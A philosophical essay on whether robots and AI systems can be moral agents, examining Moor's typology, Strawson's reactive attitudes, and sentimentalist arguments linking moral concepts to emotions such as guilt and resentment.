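# Can robots be moral agents? The psychological and biological bases of moral practice as a criterion

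## What a moral agent is, and what the question about robots asks

A moral agent, such as an ordinary adult human, is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether a robot could be one, and some sceptics base their answer on the psychology and biology underlying human morality. People feel guilt when they do wrong and resentment when others wrong them. They also feel pain and care about some of the people and animals around them. These sceptics hold that a robot with none of these capacities cannot be a moral agent, however well it behaves. "Robot" in this debate covers artificial systems generally, including software without a body, such as the language models behind chatbots.

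MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand* describes E-BAR, a machine built by MIT engineers, as a set of robotic handlebars that follows a person around the home. It can lift someone from a chair, and airbags in its arms inflate to catch a fall. For now a human steers it by remote control, and its airbag system cannot predict falls. Suppose a later model that needs no operator is following an old man down the corridor of a care home. Its sensors detect that he is losing his balance, but the airbags do not inflate, and he breaks a hip. His daughter is furious, and the question is whether it makes sense for her to be furious with the robot.

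If a nurse had been in the robot's place and had fainted, the daughter would have nothing to blame her for. If the nurse had been holding up another patient, she would have a justification, which the daughter might accept. But if she saw the old man totter and could not be bothered to move, the daughter will blame her. In doing so, the daughter assumes that the nurse could see his fall as something to prevent, that seeing this could have moved her to act, and that she can now take in the complaint and answer it. *Robots to Blame?*, a conference paper on social robots in roles that only people used to fill, argues that we should not blame robots, because doing so fails the rational constraints on blame and is also morally wrong in itself. Whether that is right depends on which of these assumptions about the nurse could also be true of a machine.

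### Agents and patients

Writers use "moral agent" in different senses. Haksar (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Moral agents*, applies the term to those who are morally accountable for at least some of their conduct, and who therefore have duties and are open to praise and blame. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that an entity might have some of these features without the others, and defines a moral agent as an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions. This report uses Semler's definition. Engineers often mean something weaker. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that several authors borrow the word "agent" from software engineering, where questions of responsibility and rights do not come up. Those who doubt that robots can be moral agents accept that a program that ranks patients by urgency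 may well be an "artificial moral agent" in the engineers' sense.

A moral patient, or "moral recipient" in Haksar's term, is a being to which others can owe something for its own sake. Babies are the clearest example of patients who are not agents. An EA Forum entry on moral patienthood notes that a baby cannot judge right from wrong or act on reasons, yet those who can should care about its well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, non-philosophers generally give infants the same highest degree of moral status as adults. A nurse who carelessly drops a baby wrongs it, though the baby wrongs nobody by pulling the nurse's hair. Haksar observes that adults may say even a two-year-old ought not to kill, and may punish the child if that does some good, without thinking that the child deserves to suffer.

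Animals are the other standard case. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, describes them as able to feel pain but unable to make justified choices, which makes them patients and not agents. Kantians deny that animals are patients, since they think cruelty to animals is wrong only because it may indirectly harm persons. There is also some dispute about whether animals can be agents, which is the subject of Simoneau-Gilbert's doctoral thesis, *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (2025). *Moral Agency* (2022), a thesis from the University of Adelaide, tentatively concludes that a few species may have a basic form of moral agency that children develop at around 18 months. It finds a stricter form only in humans, and no earlier than about three and a half years. These disputes are about which beings count as patients or agents, and they leave the distinction intact because the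 capacity to suffer does not by itself make a being answerable for anything.

Haksar thinks a moral agent must also be a moral patient, except in a weak sense of "agent" that includes robots and corporations. Müller reports the general assumption, which goes back to Kant, that every moral agent deserves respect and so is also a patient, but adds that artificial agents may be exceptions. Semler takes seriously the possibility of an agent that is not a patient, since if patients must be conscious and agents need not be, a robot could have obligations to the old man while nobody had any to the robot. So whether the daughter can blame the robot for the fall is a separate question from whether the care home would wrong the robot by scrapping it afterwards.

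### From causing harm to being responsible

A person who says that the robot "did wrong" may have any of four things in mind, and they are easy to run together.

The robot may simply have caused harm, which requires no agency. Véliz (2021) makes this point in *Moral zombies* with the example of hurricanes.

Or the speaker may mean that the robot's behaviour fell short of what morality requires, which can be true whatever produced the behaviour. A robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it has behaved well, but in Véliz's view it is only carrying out an instruction in its program, and the person's struggle is not its reason for helping. The philosopher James Moor makes the same distinction in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, between acting *according to* ethics and acting *from* it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a paper on language models,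 similarly distinguishes moral performance, the production of morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons.

Acting for a moral reason requires more, and Semler breaks down what it involves. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A man called Aleks can walk home by a short path, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. To act for a moral reason, he has to notice the bystander. He also has to treat the injury as counting against the short path, because a person can notice a morally relevant fact and give it no weight. And he must be able to act on such considerations, so that he would choose differently if the facts were different. Philosophers call this capacity to recognise reasons as reasons, and to change one's action when they change, reasons-responsiveness.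 The care robot in the story met the first of these conditions when it detected the fall. For the fall to have been a reason for it, the harm to the old man would have had to weigh in its choice, and to weigh differently if, say, inflating the airbags would have knocked over someone else.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Véliz holds that a reason is something that matters to the agent, and that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Semler holds that an agent acts for a moral reason, with or without feelings, if it helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes an external test based on function. If a system responds well to new kinds of case, develops principles that do not reduce to the ones its makers supplied, and influences human moral agents who can learn from it, then the best explanation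 is that it has moral capacities of its own. A sceptic will reply that this test assumes the answer by leaving feeling out from the start.

Responsibility is the last of the four. A four-year-old who gives her biscuit to a crying brother may well do it for his sake, but if she had eaten it herself, few adults would hold her to account as they would another adult. Some philosophers have also tried to separate moral agency from responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that an agent is *accountable* for a good or evil if it is the source of it, and *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states. A robot could then be a moral agent without being responsible. Véliz rejects the distinction on the ground that being a moral agent just is being responsible for one's moral actions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*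 (2025) rejects it too, noting that people swat flies but that there is little value in describing this as holding the fly responsible, or in calling the fly a moral agent. That leaves machines with only what Moor calls causal responsibility, in the sense that the fault lay in the robot, so somebody should repair it. The daughter could accept this and still have no one to be angry with except the people who designed the robot and put it in the corridor.

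### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's typology, which he first published in 2006, is still the usual reference point for this discussion. It has four kinds.

- An **ethical impact agent** is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations in its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine must hand over the right amount of money.
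- An **explicit ethical agent** can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable course when principles conflict. Moor's example comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before they act, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.
- A **full ethical agent** makes ethical judgments of this sort and also has consciousness, intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something) and free will. The example is a normal adult human.

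One machine can be several kinds of agent. The E-BAR is an impact agent and, because of its airbags, also an implicit one. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

In 2009 Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic, but that description is now dated. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had leading language models write rubrics listing what a good moral analysis of a given case should cover. The models' rubrics captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written rubrics and contained more than twice as many unique relevant considerations as those rubrics did. Finding the morally relevant features of varied cases is a large part of what Moor asked of an explicit ethical agent, though the result does not show whether the models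 do it from ethics or only according to it.

Critics have objected to where Moor draws his lines. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all, and Véliz holds that explicit and full ethical agents are the same kind. The typology is also limited because Moor includes consciousness in his definition of a full ethical agent on the grounds that normal adults have it. Normal adults are the only clear example anyone has, but describing them leaves open which of their features moral agency requires.

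### The vocabulary of feeling

Much of the argument about those features depends on a few terms from the philosophy of mind. A being has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like for that being to be in its states. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Seeing a square is a conscious experience, but it need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Both differ from *access* consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for memory, reasoning and the like. Semler takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the dispute is about whether it also needs phenomenal consciousness or sentience.

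To isolate the role of feeling, philosophers imagine a zombie, a functional duplicate of a human being that feels nothing. A zombie that touches a hot stove screams and pulls back its hand but feels no pain. Philosophers of mind devised the zombie as an argument against physicalism, the theory that everything is physical, and in that argument it is usually a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human. A robot made of metal and silicon could not be such a copy, but it might duplicate some or all of what a human does, and this functional likeness is what matters for questions about robots. A zombie nurse would rush to the old man, or fail to, in the same circumstances as a human nurse, and would apologise afterwards in the same words. Because she matches the human nurse in behaviour and competence, anyone who denies that she is a moral agent must think that moral agency requires feeling.

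The same distinction applies to empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to represent correctly what another being feels, while affective empathy is feeling something of it oneself. A care robot that could recognize pain from a grimace and a change of gait would have at least a little cognitive empathy, but might have no affective empathy.

### Three strengths of the sceptical claim

"Robots cannot be moral agents" can mean that no current robot is one, that no robot without certain features could be one, or that no robot could ever be one. Quite different evidence bears on each claim.

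The claim that current robots are not moral agents is the easiest to defend, and people accept it for unrelated reasons. *A Moral Agency Framework* accepts it partly because digital systems can change in ways and at speeds that humans cannot. Semler thinks that moral agency does not require consciousness, but still denies that simple chatbots are moral agents. Agreement that the robot in the corridor is not to blame is therefore very weak evidence of what a robot would need to be blameworthy.

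Few philosophers say outright that no robot could ever be a moral agent. Müller finds that writers who dismiss robot rights mostly mean that present and foreseeable machines lack the necessary properties. He says Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä come close to the stronger view. They argue that robots cannot be responsible because their designers made them and in that sense manipulated them. This argument would exclude even a robot that felt everything a human feels. The other argument for the stronger view starts from the premise that no machine could be conscious, which some biological views of consciousness imply. A minority of specialists hold this premise. In a 2020 survey that *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites, about 22 per cent of philosophers of mind rejected or leaned towards rejecting consciousness in future AI systems, while about 50 per cent accepted it or leaned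 that way.

The subject here is the conditional claim that no robot could be a moral agent without certain psychological and biological features. Raffaele Rodogno's 2016 chapter "Robots and the Limits of Morality" makes a claim of this kind, and *What do we owe to intelligent robots?* notes his admission that robots might become full moral agents in the future. The conditional claim is not a prediction about what engineers will build. A single possible robot that was a moral agent but lacked the features would refute it, which is why its opponents often appeal to philosophical zombies. Its defenders have the harder job of showing that moral agency itself depends on a feature such as guilt, pain or care, not just that humans rely on it.

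## Moral practice as the test of moral agency

Sceptics who want to show that moral agency itself depends on feeling often start from moral practice, the ways people hold one another to moral norms. People blame, apologise, forgive, justify themselves and teach their children to do the same. Sceptics examine these activities and ask what a being must be like to take part in them. If taking part requires guilt, and if only a being that can take part is a moral agent, then a robot that cannot feel guilt is not a moral agent. Observing the practice can support the claim that taking part requires guilt, but it cannot by itself establish that moral agency requires the ability to take part, because that is a claim about what moral agency is.

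### A broken promise

Suppose a night nurse at a care home promises an old man's daughter that she will call if he falls. He falls at two in the morning, nobody calls, and the daughter finds out when she visits the next day.

The daughter resents the nurse for leaving her ignorant. A storm that brought down the telephone lines would have left her just as ignorant, but she would not have resented the storm. She is hurt by how little the nurse seems to have cared about her. She can feel this only because she minds how other people regard her, and the feeling makes sense only if the nurse is a being that regards people well or badly.

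The daughter then says, "You promised." The nurse has to hear this as a claim on her, not only as a report of what she said the day before. To do so, she needs the concept of a promise, including the idea that it binds her even when keeping it is inconvenient.

She may have an excuse, such as having spent the night with another resident who had stopped breathing. Giving an excuse takes memory, some knowledge of one's own reasons, and a sense of which reasons the other person ought to accept.

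But suppose the nurse just didn't want to have the conversation. If she is a decent person, she will feel guilty, meaning that she now makes the daughter's complaint against herself and is pained by it. So she apologises and asks the daughter to forgive her. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) held that in asking for forgiveness, the nurse acknowledges that the daughter could properly resent her attitude, and repudiates that attitude for the future. She must therefore be able to take responsibility for a past act and commit herself to acting differently. In Strawson's account, the daughter forgives her by accepting the repudiation and forswearing her resentment, which she can do only if she felt some resentment.

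Much of this seems to require no feeling. A robot with a reliable log could give a fuller excuse than the nurse, and it might be more likely to keep a promise to telephone next time. A language model can already write the apology. The sceptic's case depends on whether a robot could feel the guilt behind the apology, and whether it could have any attitude to the daughter, good or bad, for her to respond to. The capacity to feel resentment matters less directly, because the robot would be in the nurse's place, not the daughter's.

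### Excuse and exemption

Strawson was writing about free will and did not discuss machines. He was responding to a dispute over determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes settle everything people do. One side thought that blame would be unjustified if determinism were true, while the other thought it would still be justified because it gets people to behave better. Strawson replied that people who defend blame by its effects overlook the attitudes it expresses. In his view, their opponents recognize these attitudes but cannot accept that the attitudes supply what that defence lacks.

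Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for people's responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show in their actions. If someone treads on a man's hand while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but he will not resent it in the same way. Resentment and gratitude respond to how others treat oneself, and indignation to how they treat third parties. Guilt, remorse and the sense of obligation go with the demands people make on themselves for the sake of others. All these attitudes rest on a demand for a certain degree of regard, and Strawson identifies the two: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." If he is right, feeling is part of moral judgement rather than a later addition to it, and a being with no such proneness would make no moral demands on itself or anyone else.

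Resentment can lapse for two different reasons. An excuse such as "she didn't know" or "it was the only way" changes how the injured person sees the injury. The nurse is still someone the daughter could resent, but this act showed no ill will. An exemption changes how she sees the agent. The simplest example is "He's only a child", but Strawson also mentions people whose picture of the world is a delusion and people whose behaviour makes no sense in terms of conscious purposes. Faced with such a person, others tend to give up the participant stance, in which they are open to the whole range of reactive attitudes, and take up the objective stance, in which they see that person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson writes that one may fight such a person, but "you cannot quarrel with him". The objective stance can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment,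 gratitude or forgiveness.

Engineers who retrain a faulty model or take it out of service are adopting the objective stance, and hardly anyone thinks their response is incomplete. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, calls it almost a foregone conclusion that robots cannot be morally responsible agents, partly because holding them accountable seems senseless. Strawson's exemptions give another reason to think so. They include, with a "perhaps", the person who never feels guilt or obligation, and he explains having a moral sense as being susceptible to such attitudes. A robot that could feel neither would be exempt on the same ground.

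It is less clear how much feeling he requires. He counts feeling "at least responsible" among the relevant attitudes, which is much milder than remorse, and he denies that a readiness to accept punishment always or commonly comes with "remorseful pangs". A woman who calmly accepts that she did wrong and sets about making amends seems to meet his standard. Someone could therefore accept most of his account and still think that a robot with very muted guilt would qualify, or even a robot with a state that only worked like guilt.

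Children show that an exemption can be partial and temporary. Parents make a four-year-old say sorry before she is sorry. They can't treat her as a full participant or purely as something to train, because she is gradually becoming capable of the attitudes herself. As Strawson puts it, "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." He gives no reason here why only a human could outgrow an exemption.

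### An ideal that no human meets

Brożek and Janik (2019), in *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?*, think that the usual theories of how a perfect moral agent decides are too abstract to use for assessing robots. A perfect utilitarian would work out how every available act affected everyone's welfare and choose the best one, even if it harmed her friends. A perfect Kantian would act only on principles she could will as laws for everyone, whatever her inclinations. Brożek and Janik argue that no human can be either kind of agent, and that a machine could approximate one more easily than a human can. Since humans are the moral agents everyone agrees on, these ideals make a poor test.

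Brożek and Janik instead derive an internal and an external condition of moral agency from the structure of human moral practices. They argue that existing AI architectures meet neither, but limit this verdict to the current stage of development. Machines fail the internal condition because emotion does not drive their behaviour, so they cannot take full part in moral practices. A machine that applied abstract rules would also fit badly into practices that rest on intuition and vary between cultures. Brożek and Janik connect this failure with the external one, because people become more likely to recognise machines as moral agents as machines become more capable of full participation.

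Their argument does show that if no human meets an ideal, meeting it cannot be necessary for moral agency. Meeting it may still be sufficient, though, and anyone who denies that a machine which met the ideal would be an agent needs a separate reason. Kantians will also deny that machines come closer to the ideals than humans do. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue that robots could not possibly meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and Kant himself thought that moral agents give the moral law to themselves, which is more than following rules without a lapse. The objection about abstract rules is also dated, because language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including its intuitions and local customs, rather than from a short list of principles. Only the objection about emotion still needs an answer.

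In his 2016 chapter, Rodogno generalizes the practice-based approach, arguing that human biology and psychology constrain what can count as a moral norm. To take an invented example, suppose someone announced that it was wrong to leave a chair facing north, but could not connect this with anything that anyone wants, fears or suffers from. Others could learn and even obey the rule, but they would have trouble seeing it as a moral rule.

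Rodogno draws two limits from this. First, nothing can be an object of moral concern for its own sake unless it can have interests that humans recognise as interests. A visitor who smashes the care home's robot wrongs the care home, and perhaps the residents, but on this view not the robot. Second, nothing can be a moral agent unless it can feel a certain range of emotions. As Semler presents it, Rodogno's reason for the second limit is that nobody can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly without mastery of moral emotions.

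The exclusion of robots is conditional, because neither limit depends on what a robot is made of. Rodogno says that robots which met both conditions would be emotive creatures with interests people could recognise. They would be so similar to humans that deciding to make one would be almost as serious as deciding to bring a human being into the world. On this view, a robot is unlikely to have obligations to the old man without anyone having obligations to it, since a being that could feel guilty about a broken promise would presumably also have things it minded losing.

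### Decisions that belong to someone

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by considering moral advice. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam loves him and is torn. He consults an app that very accurately replicates the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

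Sparrow expects most readers to find this foolish, though nobody would object to using an app to work out the cost of a mortgage or letting a good mechanic decide how to repair a car. If the mechanic was wrong, the owner could fairly say he had made the right choice given what he knew. Adam could not say the same, because any remorse would be about *his* decision. Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person in a way that a calculation is not.

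Sparrow says something similar about people who give advice. Their experience and the seriousness with which they speak give their words weight, so the same sentence can be profound when a person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. He argues that a machine has no such life behind its words and therefore has no moral authority. It also cannot face a dilemma of its own, because people would have to be able to make sense of its feeling remorse. They would need to see its "life" as blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness, and its body and face would have to be expressive enough for them to tell real remorse from sham. Sparrow limits this claim to "the foreseeable future", but he admits that he struggles to imagine the situation changing, and he suspects that if it did, it would be unclear whether the thing was still a machine.

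Sparrow's argument about authority does little to settle who is a moral agent. A glib nineteen-year-old may have no moral authority, but his friends can still blame him for breaking a promise. Remorse is more relevant, but here Sparrow relies on a claim about what other people could be justified in believing. He argues that no output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether it matched an inner state, and that this doubt undermines the distinction between true and false remorse in a machine. He takes from Wittgenstein the view that people ordinarily see emotion in a face rather than infer it from evidence. Those who reject that view will answer that a machine might feel remorse even if nobody could know. The example of Adam is still good because it shows that a moral decision normally matters to the person who makes it. Nothing in the example suggests that the father's life or death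 mattered to the app.

### From description to requirement

Each of these accounts describes human beings and then states what a robot would need. Critics object that this approach is human-centred. Semler warns against mistaking the common case for a necessity, because even if human moral agency requires emotion, something else might serve the same function in a different kind of being. Similarly, someone who had met only hearing people might conclude that language requires a voice, until she met people who signed.

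Companies are the closest existing test case. People resent a company that breaks its word and demand an apology from it, although the company as such feels nothing. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List argues that companies and AI both involve goal-directed agents that are not human, and that both require people to rethink some of their human-centred moral assumptions. But the parallel is imperfect because a robot has no members. A company does, and as Semler acknowledges, they are conscious and some of them may feel guilty about what the company did.

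*Patiency is not a virtue* objects more radically that societies constantly rebuild both their artefacts and their ethical systems. On this view, people have to decide what place they ought to give AI systems, and nobody can simply discover whether robots should have moral agency. That seems to go too far, because what robots can do still matters, whatever people decide about them. A society could decide to hold toddlers responsible for everything they did, but it would be making a mistake about toddlers.

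The best reply to the charge of human-centredness comes from Strawson. He holds that people can criticise and justify particular responses from within the practice, but that the framework of attitudes as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside. Nobody has an independent idea of responsibility for checking whether the practice picks out the right beings. On this view, someone who calls a robot responsible although it has none of these attitudes has changed the meaning of the word. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book on Strawson's argument, distinguishes this conceptual reading from a psychological one, on which people cannot abandon the attitudes. It finds neither reading sufficient alone, since neither explains why Strawson twice accuses his opponent of some kind of contradiction. Only the conceptual reading is of much use to the sceptic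 about robots, because the fact that humans cannot stop resenting one another does not show what a robot would need to be a moral agent.

Even so, the reply gives the sceptic only limited support. Strawson was defending the practice against the suggestion that everyone might give it up, and nobody would have to give it up to admit a robot. The people in the care home would still feel guilt and resentment, and the question would be whether one member of the community could lack these attitudes. Strawson does say that they come together in a person, and that someone with only some of them would be a "moral idiot or a saint". But he traces the connection to "our human nature and our membership of human communities", which a robot may not share. He is also wary of treating his own culture's forms of these attitudes as essential to morality. His firmest conclusion is that without any form of them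 there might be nothing intelligible as *human* society, which does not rule out a non-human participant that lacks them.

Scholars also disagree somewhat about how Strawson justifies the practice. McGeer (2014) finds a consequentialist strand in his defence of it, alongside his appeals to human nature and everyday practice. If part of the point of blame is its effect on conduct, it matters whether a robot improves its behaviour when people blame it. Gogoshin draws on actual responsibility practices to question whether robots must remain outside the moral community.

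The sceptic therefore needs an argument that does not depend on what is usual among humans. The most promising one starts from the daughter's resentment. She wanted the nurse to have some regard for her, and if a robot had broken the promise instead, an accurate log and a telephone call the next time would not show whether it had any. Semler thinks that a robot without feelings could still desire that other people be well off, and could be praiseworthy for acting on moral reasons, even if praising it to make it happy would be pointless. Semler also expects that people who hold emotion-centred theories of responsibility, such as Strawson's, will not be convinced. To defend their view, they would have to show that such a desire falls short of goodwill, or that a being without moral emotions could not understand what was wrong with breaking the promise.

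## Moral emotions and the concept of wrongness

Rodogno argues that a being without moral emotions could not understand what was wrong with breaking the promise, because it would not have the concept of moral wrongness. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A moral agent must possess the concept *morally wrong*.
2. Nobody possesses that concept without having mastered when certain emotions, such as guilt and resentment, are warranted.
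3. Nobody can master this without being able to feel those emotions.
4. Current robots cannot feel them.
5. So current robots are not moral agents.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first three premises apply to any being. Only premise 4 mentions robots, and a new kind of robot could make it false.

Semler accepts that moral agents need moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but on Semler's view they are not moral agents because they do not have such concepts yet. An agent does not need a complete or correct moral theory, only some sense of what belongs to morality, and this plausibly includes telling moral norms from conventions. A nurse who thought that wearing the wrong shoes and dropping a patient were the same kind of offence would lack part of this sense. One might doubt even this requirement, since a nurse who lunges to catch a falling man acts for an excellent moral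 reason and is probably not thinking about wrongness. But the daughter's complaint about the telephone call is that the nurse did wrong, and someone who could not understand that complaint could hardly answer for what she did.

Semler and Rodogno also roughly agree that having a concept means being able to use it appropriately and accurately, an account that Semler takes from Rodogno's chapter. Since this account doesn't explicitly require consciousness, they can dispute whether a being with no moral emotions could use the concept *wrong* as well as people do. A sceptic could have ruled out that dispute by saying that only a conscious being has real concepts.

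### Gibbard's analysis of wrongness

The premise that ties wrongness to emotion belongs to a tradition going back to David Hume. *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, a University of Georgia thesis, quotes his remark that you will not find the vice in an action "till you turn your reflexion into your own breast" and discover a feeling of disapproval there.

On the simplest sentimentalist theory, a person who calls stealing wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* explains why hardly anyone accepts this theory as it stands. If Ann says that eating people is wrong and Beth, a committed cannibal, says that it is not, each is reporting her own attitude, and both reports could be true. They would disagree no more than two people who introduce themselves by different names. The theory also leaves very little room for moral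 error, because a person could get a moral question wrong only by misreading her own feelings.

Neo-sentimentalists also connect evaluative judgment with emotion, but less directly. *Values and Emotions* defines their view as the claim that judging something to have an evaluative property is judging that some emotional response to it is appropriate. To think an act shameful is to think that shame would be appropriate, whether or not anybody feels it. Ann and Beth can then disagree about whether an emotion is appropriate, and either of them could be mistaken.

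Allan Gibbard gave the best-known version for morality in 1990. On his analysis, to think that stealing is wrong is to think it rational to feel guilt for stealing and to resent others who steal, unless something such as ignorance or force excuses them. So when the daughter thinks the nurse did wrong, she thinks it makes sense for her to resent the nurse and for the nurse to feel guilty. For Gibbard, thinking that a feeling makes sense means accepting norms that permit it, and accepting a norm means tending to act and feel in ways that one is prepared to stand by in discussion with others. He thinks humans evolved this capacity because it allowed them to coordinate by talking. In Rodogno's phrase, someone who has the concept of wrongness must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which means knowing when people ought to feel them.

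An obvious worry is that Gibbard's analysis is circular. If guilt is the painful judgement that one has done wrong, the analysis says that an act is wrong when it warrants the judgement that it is wrong. *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, which defends an analysis of this type, calls this worry perhaps the greatest initial source of opposition. Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, finds Gibbard's critics persuasive and adds that no special moral feeling seems to distinguish moral disapproval from other kinds.

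The usual answer is that an emotion need not contain a judgement. People can worry while judging that everything is all right, and many philosophers think that animals and small children have emotions without having evaluative concepts. Other sentimentalists accept the circularity. John McDowell calls evaluative properties and our responses to them "siblings", neither of which comes first, and David Wiggins argues that nobody can identify the relevant response without already having the concept of the property. A definition of wrongness would fail if it were circular in this way, but Rodogno does not need one. If guilt and the concept of wrongness each require the other, a robot that cannot feel guilt still lacks the concept.

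### When an emotion fits

Calling an emotion "appropriate" can mean several things. D'Arms and Jacobson (2000), in *The moralistic fallacy*, single out one of them, which they call fittingness. An emotion is fitting if it accurately presents its object as having certain evaluative features. Their example is envy. Roughly, a man who envies a colleague's promotion sees her in a bad light for having something desirable that he lacks. If the promotion is desirable and he has nothing as good, his envy is fitting, even if it is petty and makes him miserable.

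Whether the night nurse feels guilty is a separate question from whether guilt would be fitting. If she failed to call because she was up all night keeping another resident alive, she may still lie awake feeling guilty about the daughter. But she did nothing wrong, so her guilt is not fitting, just as fear of a harmless spider is not fitting. If she simply did not want to have the conversation, guilt would be fitting even if she felt none and slept soundly. The judgement that she did wrong is therefore not a prediction that she will feel guilty. The person who makes the judgement need not feel anything either. The daughter might be furious on Tuesday and worn out by Friday, yet still think that the nurse did wrong.

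People can also have good reasons to feel an emotion that have nothing to do with whether it fits. In a standard example, an evil demon threatens to smite a man unless he admires it. The threat gives him an excellent reason to admire the demon, but it does not make the demon admirable. Similarly, the manager of the care home might want the nurse to feel guilty because a tearful apology would stop the family from suing, but this has no bearing on whether guilt fits what she did. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, a later book by D'Arms and Jacobson, describes the reverse case. Amusement at a racist joke may be fitting, because the joke is funny, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Someone who concludes that the joke cannot be funny because it is wrong to laugh commits the moralistic fallacy.

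To master the concept of wrongness, a robot would have to know when guilt is fitting, not only when people feel it. A robot that had learnt from a million conversations when nurses feel guilty would misjudge the exhausted nurse who blames herself without reason and the lazy nurse who feels no guilt. Rodogno claims that a robot could not know when guilt is fitting without being capable of guilt.

Rodogno can use D'Arms and Jacobson's account of fittingness, but their theory gives him doubtful support on wrongness itself. Berker (2025) points out in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* that they restrict the theory to what they call "the sentimentalist values", which include being funny, disgusting or fearsome and can conflict with moral values. Vida Yao does find a consequence for ethics in their view, which is that any adequate ethical position must respect the fact that natural emotions give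 reasons to all normal human beings, and only to them. A robot would then have no such reasons of its own, but it might still be able to find out what reasons humans have. Rodogno has to rely on Gibbard, or someone like him, for the claim that wrongness in particular is a matter of fitting emotion.

### A blind woman's concept of red

Rodogno uses an analogy with colour to argue that one must be able to feel the emotions. On this account, the concept *red* consists partly in the justified visual experience of seeing red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches could pick the red jumper out of a drawer. She could also know that scarlet things are red and that a ripe tomato is redder than an unripe one. Rodogno grants that she could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but argues that she would not grasp the connections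 between colours and mental states such as happiness, tiredness and calm, "because these connections work precisely through the specific phenomenology of different colors". A sighted person, for example, can tell by looking at a pale blue bedroom and a bright red one which is more restful.

A robot could resemble the blind woman if it identified wrong acts as reliably as her device identifies red things but missed some of what their wrongness involves. Suppose the nurse sends a cheerful two-line apology and the daughter becomes angrier. Most people see immediately that she is angrier because the tone shows that the nurse is not troubled by what she did. A robot that had never felt guilt might correctly classify the message as an apology and expect it to help.

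McDowell also compares values with colours, but he notes that a red thing is disposed to cause a certain experience, whereas a valuable thing *merits* a certain attitude. This difference partly helps Rodogno's case. The blind woman's device works because it measures a physical property that corresponds closely enough to redness, and nobody has a comparable measure of wrongness. The robot's builders would have to rely on the judgements of people who do feel guilt and resentment.

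People can argue about whether an emotion is merited, which weakens the analogy with colour. No argument will make a blind woman see red, but a man who resents his friend's silence may well stop when he learns that the friend was in hospital, and agree that his resentment was unfair. If reasons settle which emotions fit, a robot that reasons well has a basis for moral judgment that the blind woman lacks for judging colour.

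### Semler's objections

Semler thinks that Rodogno requires too much for someone to have a concept, and appeals to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physical world but lives in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns something new when she first sees red, but Semler observes that both sides seem to assume she already had the concept *red*. Without it, she could not have wondered what red looked like. If Mary can have the concept without the experience, so can the blind woman, and a robot might have the concept *morally wrong* without ever having felt guilty. Semler adds that nobody possesses any concept in its entirety, so a gap in the robot's grasp of *morally wrong* is not enough to exclude the robot.

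A neo-sentimentalist can grant that Mary has a concept of red but deny that it is the same one sighted people have. Some philosophers who think Jackson's story doesn't threaten physicalism likewise say that when Mary leaves the room, she acquires a new concept of a property she already knew about. The dispute is then about which concept of wrongness a moral agent needs. Mary can know that tomatoes are red and be completely indifferent to it, but someone who regards an act as wrong regards it as calling for guilt, and so as something to avoid. McDowell holds that someone who isn't moved in the right way by a situation doesn't even have a virtuous person's conception of it.

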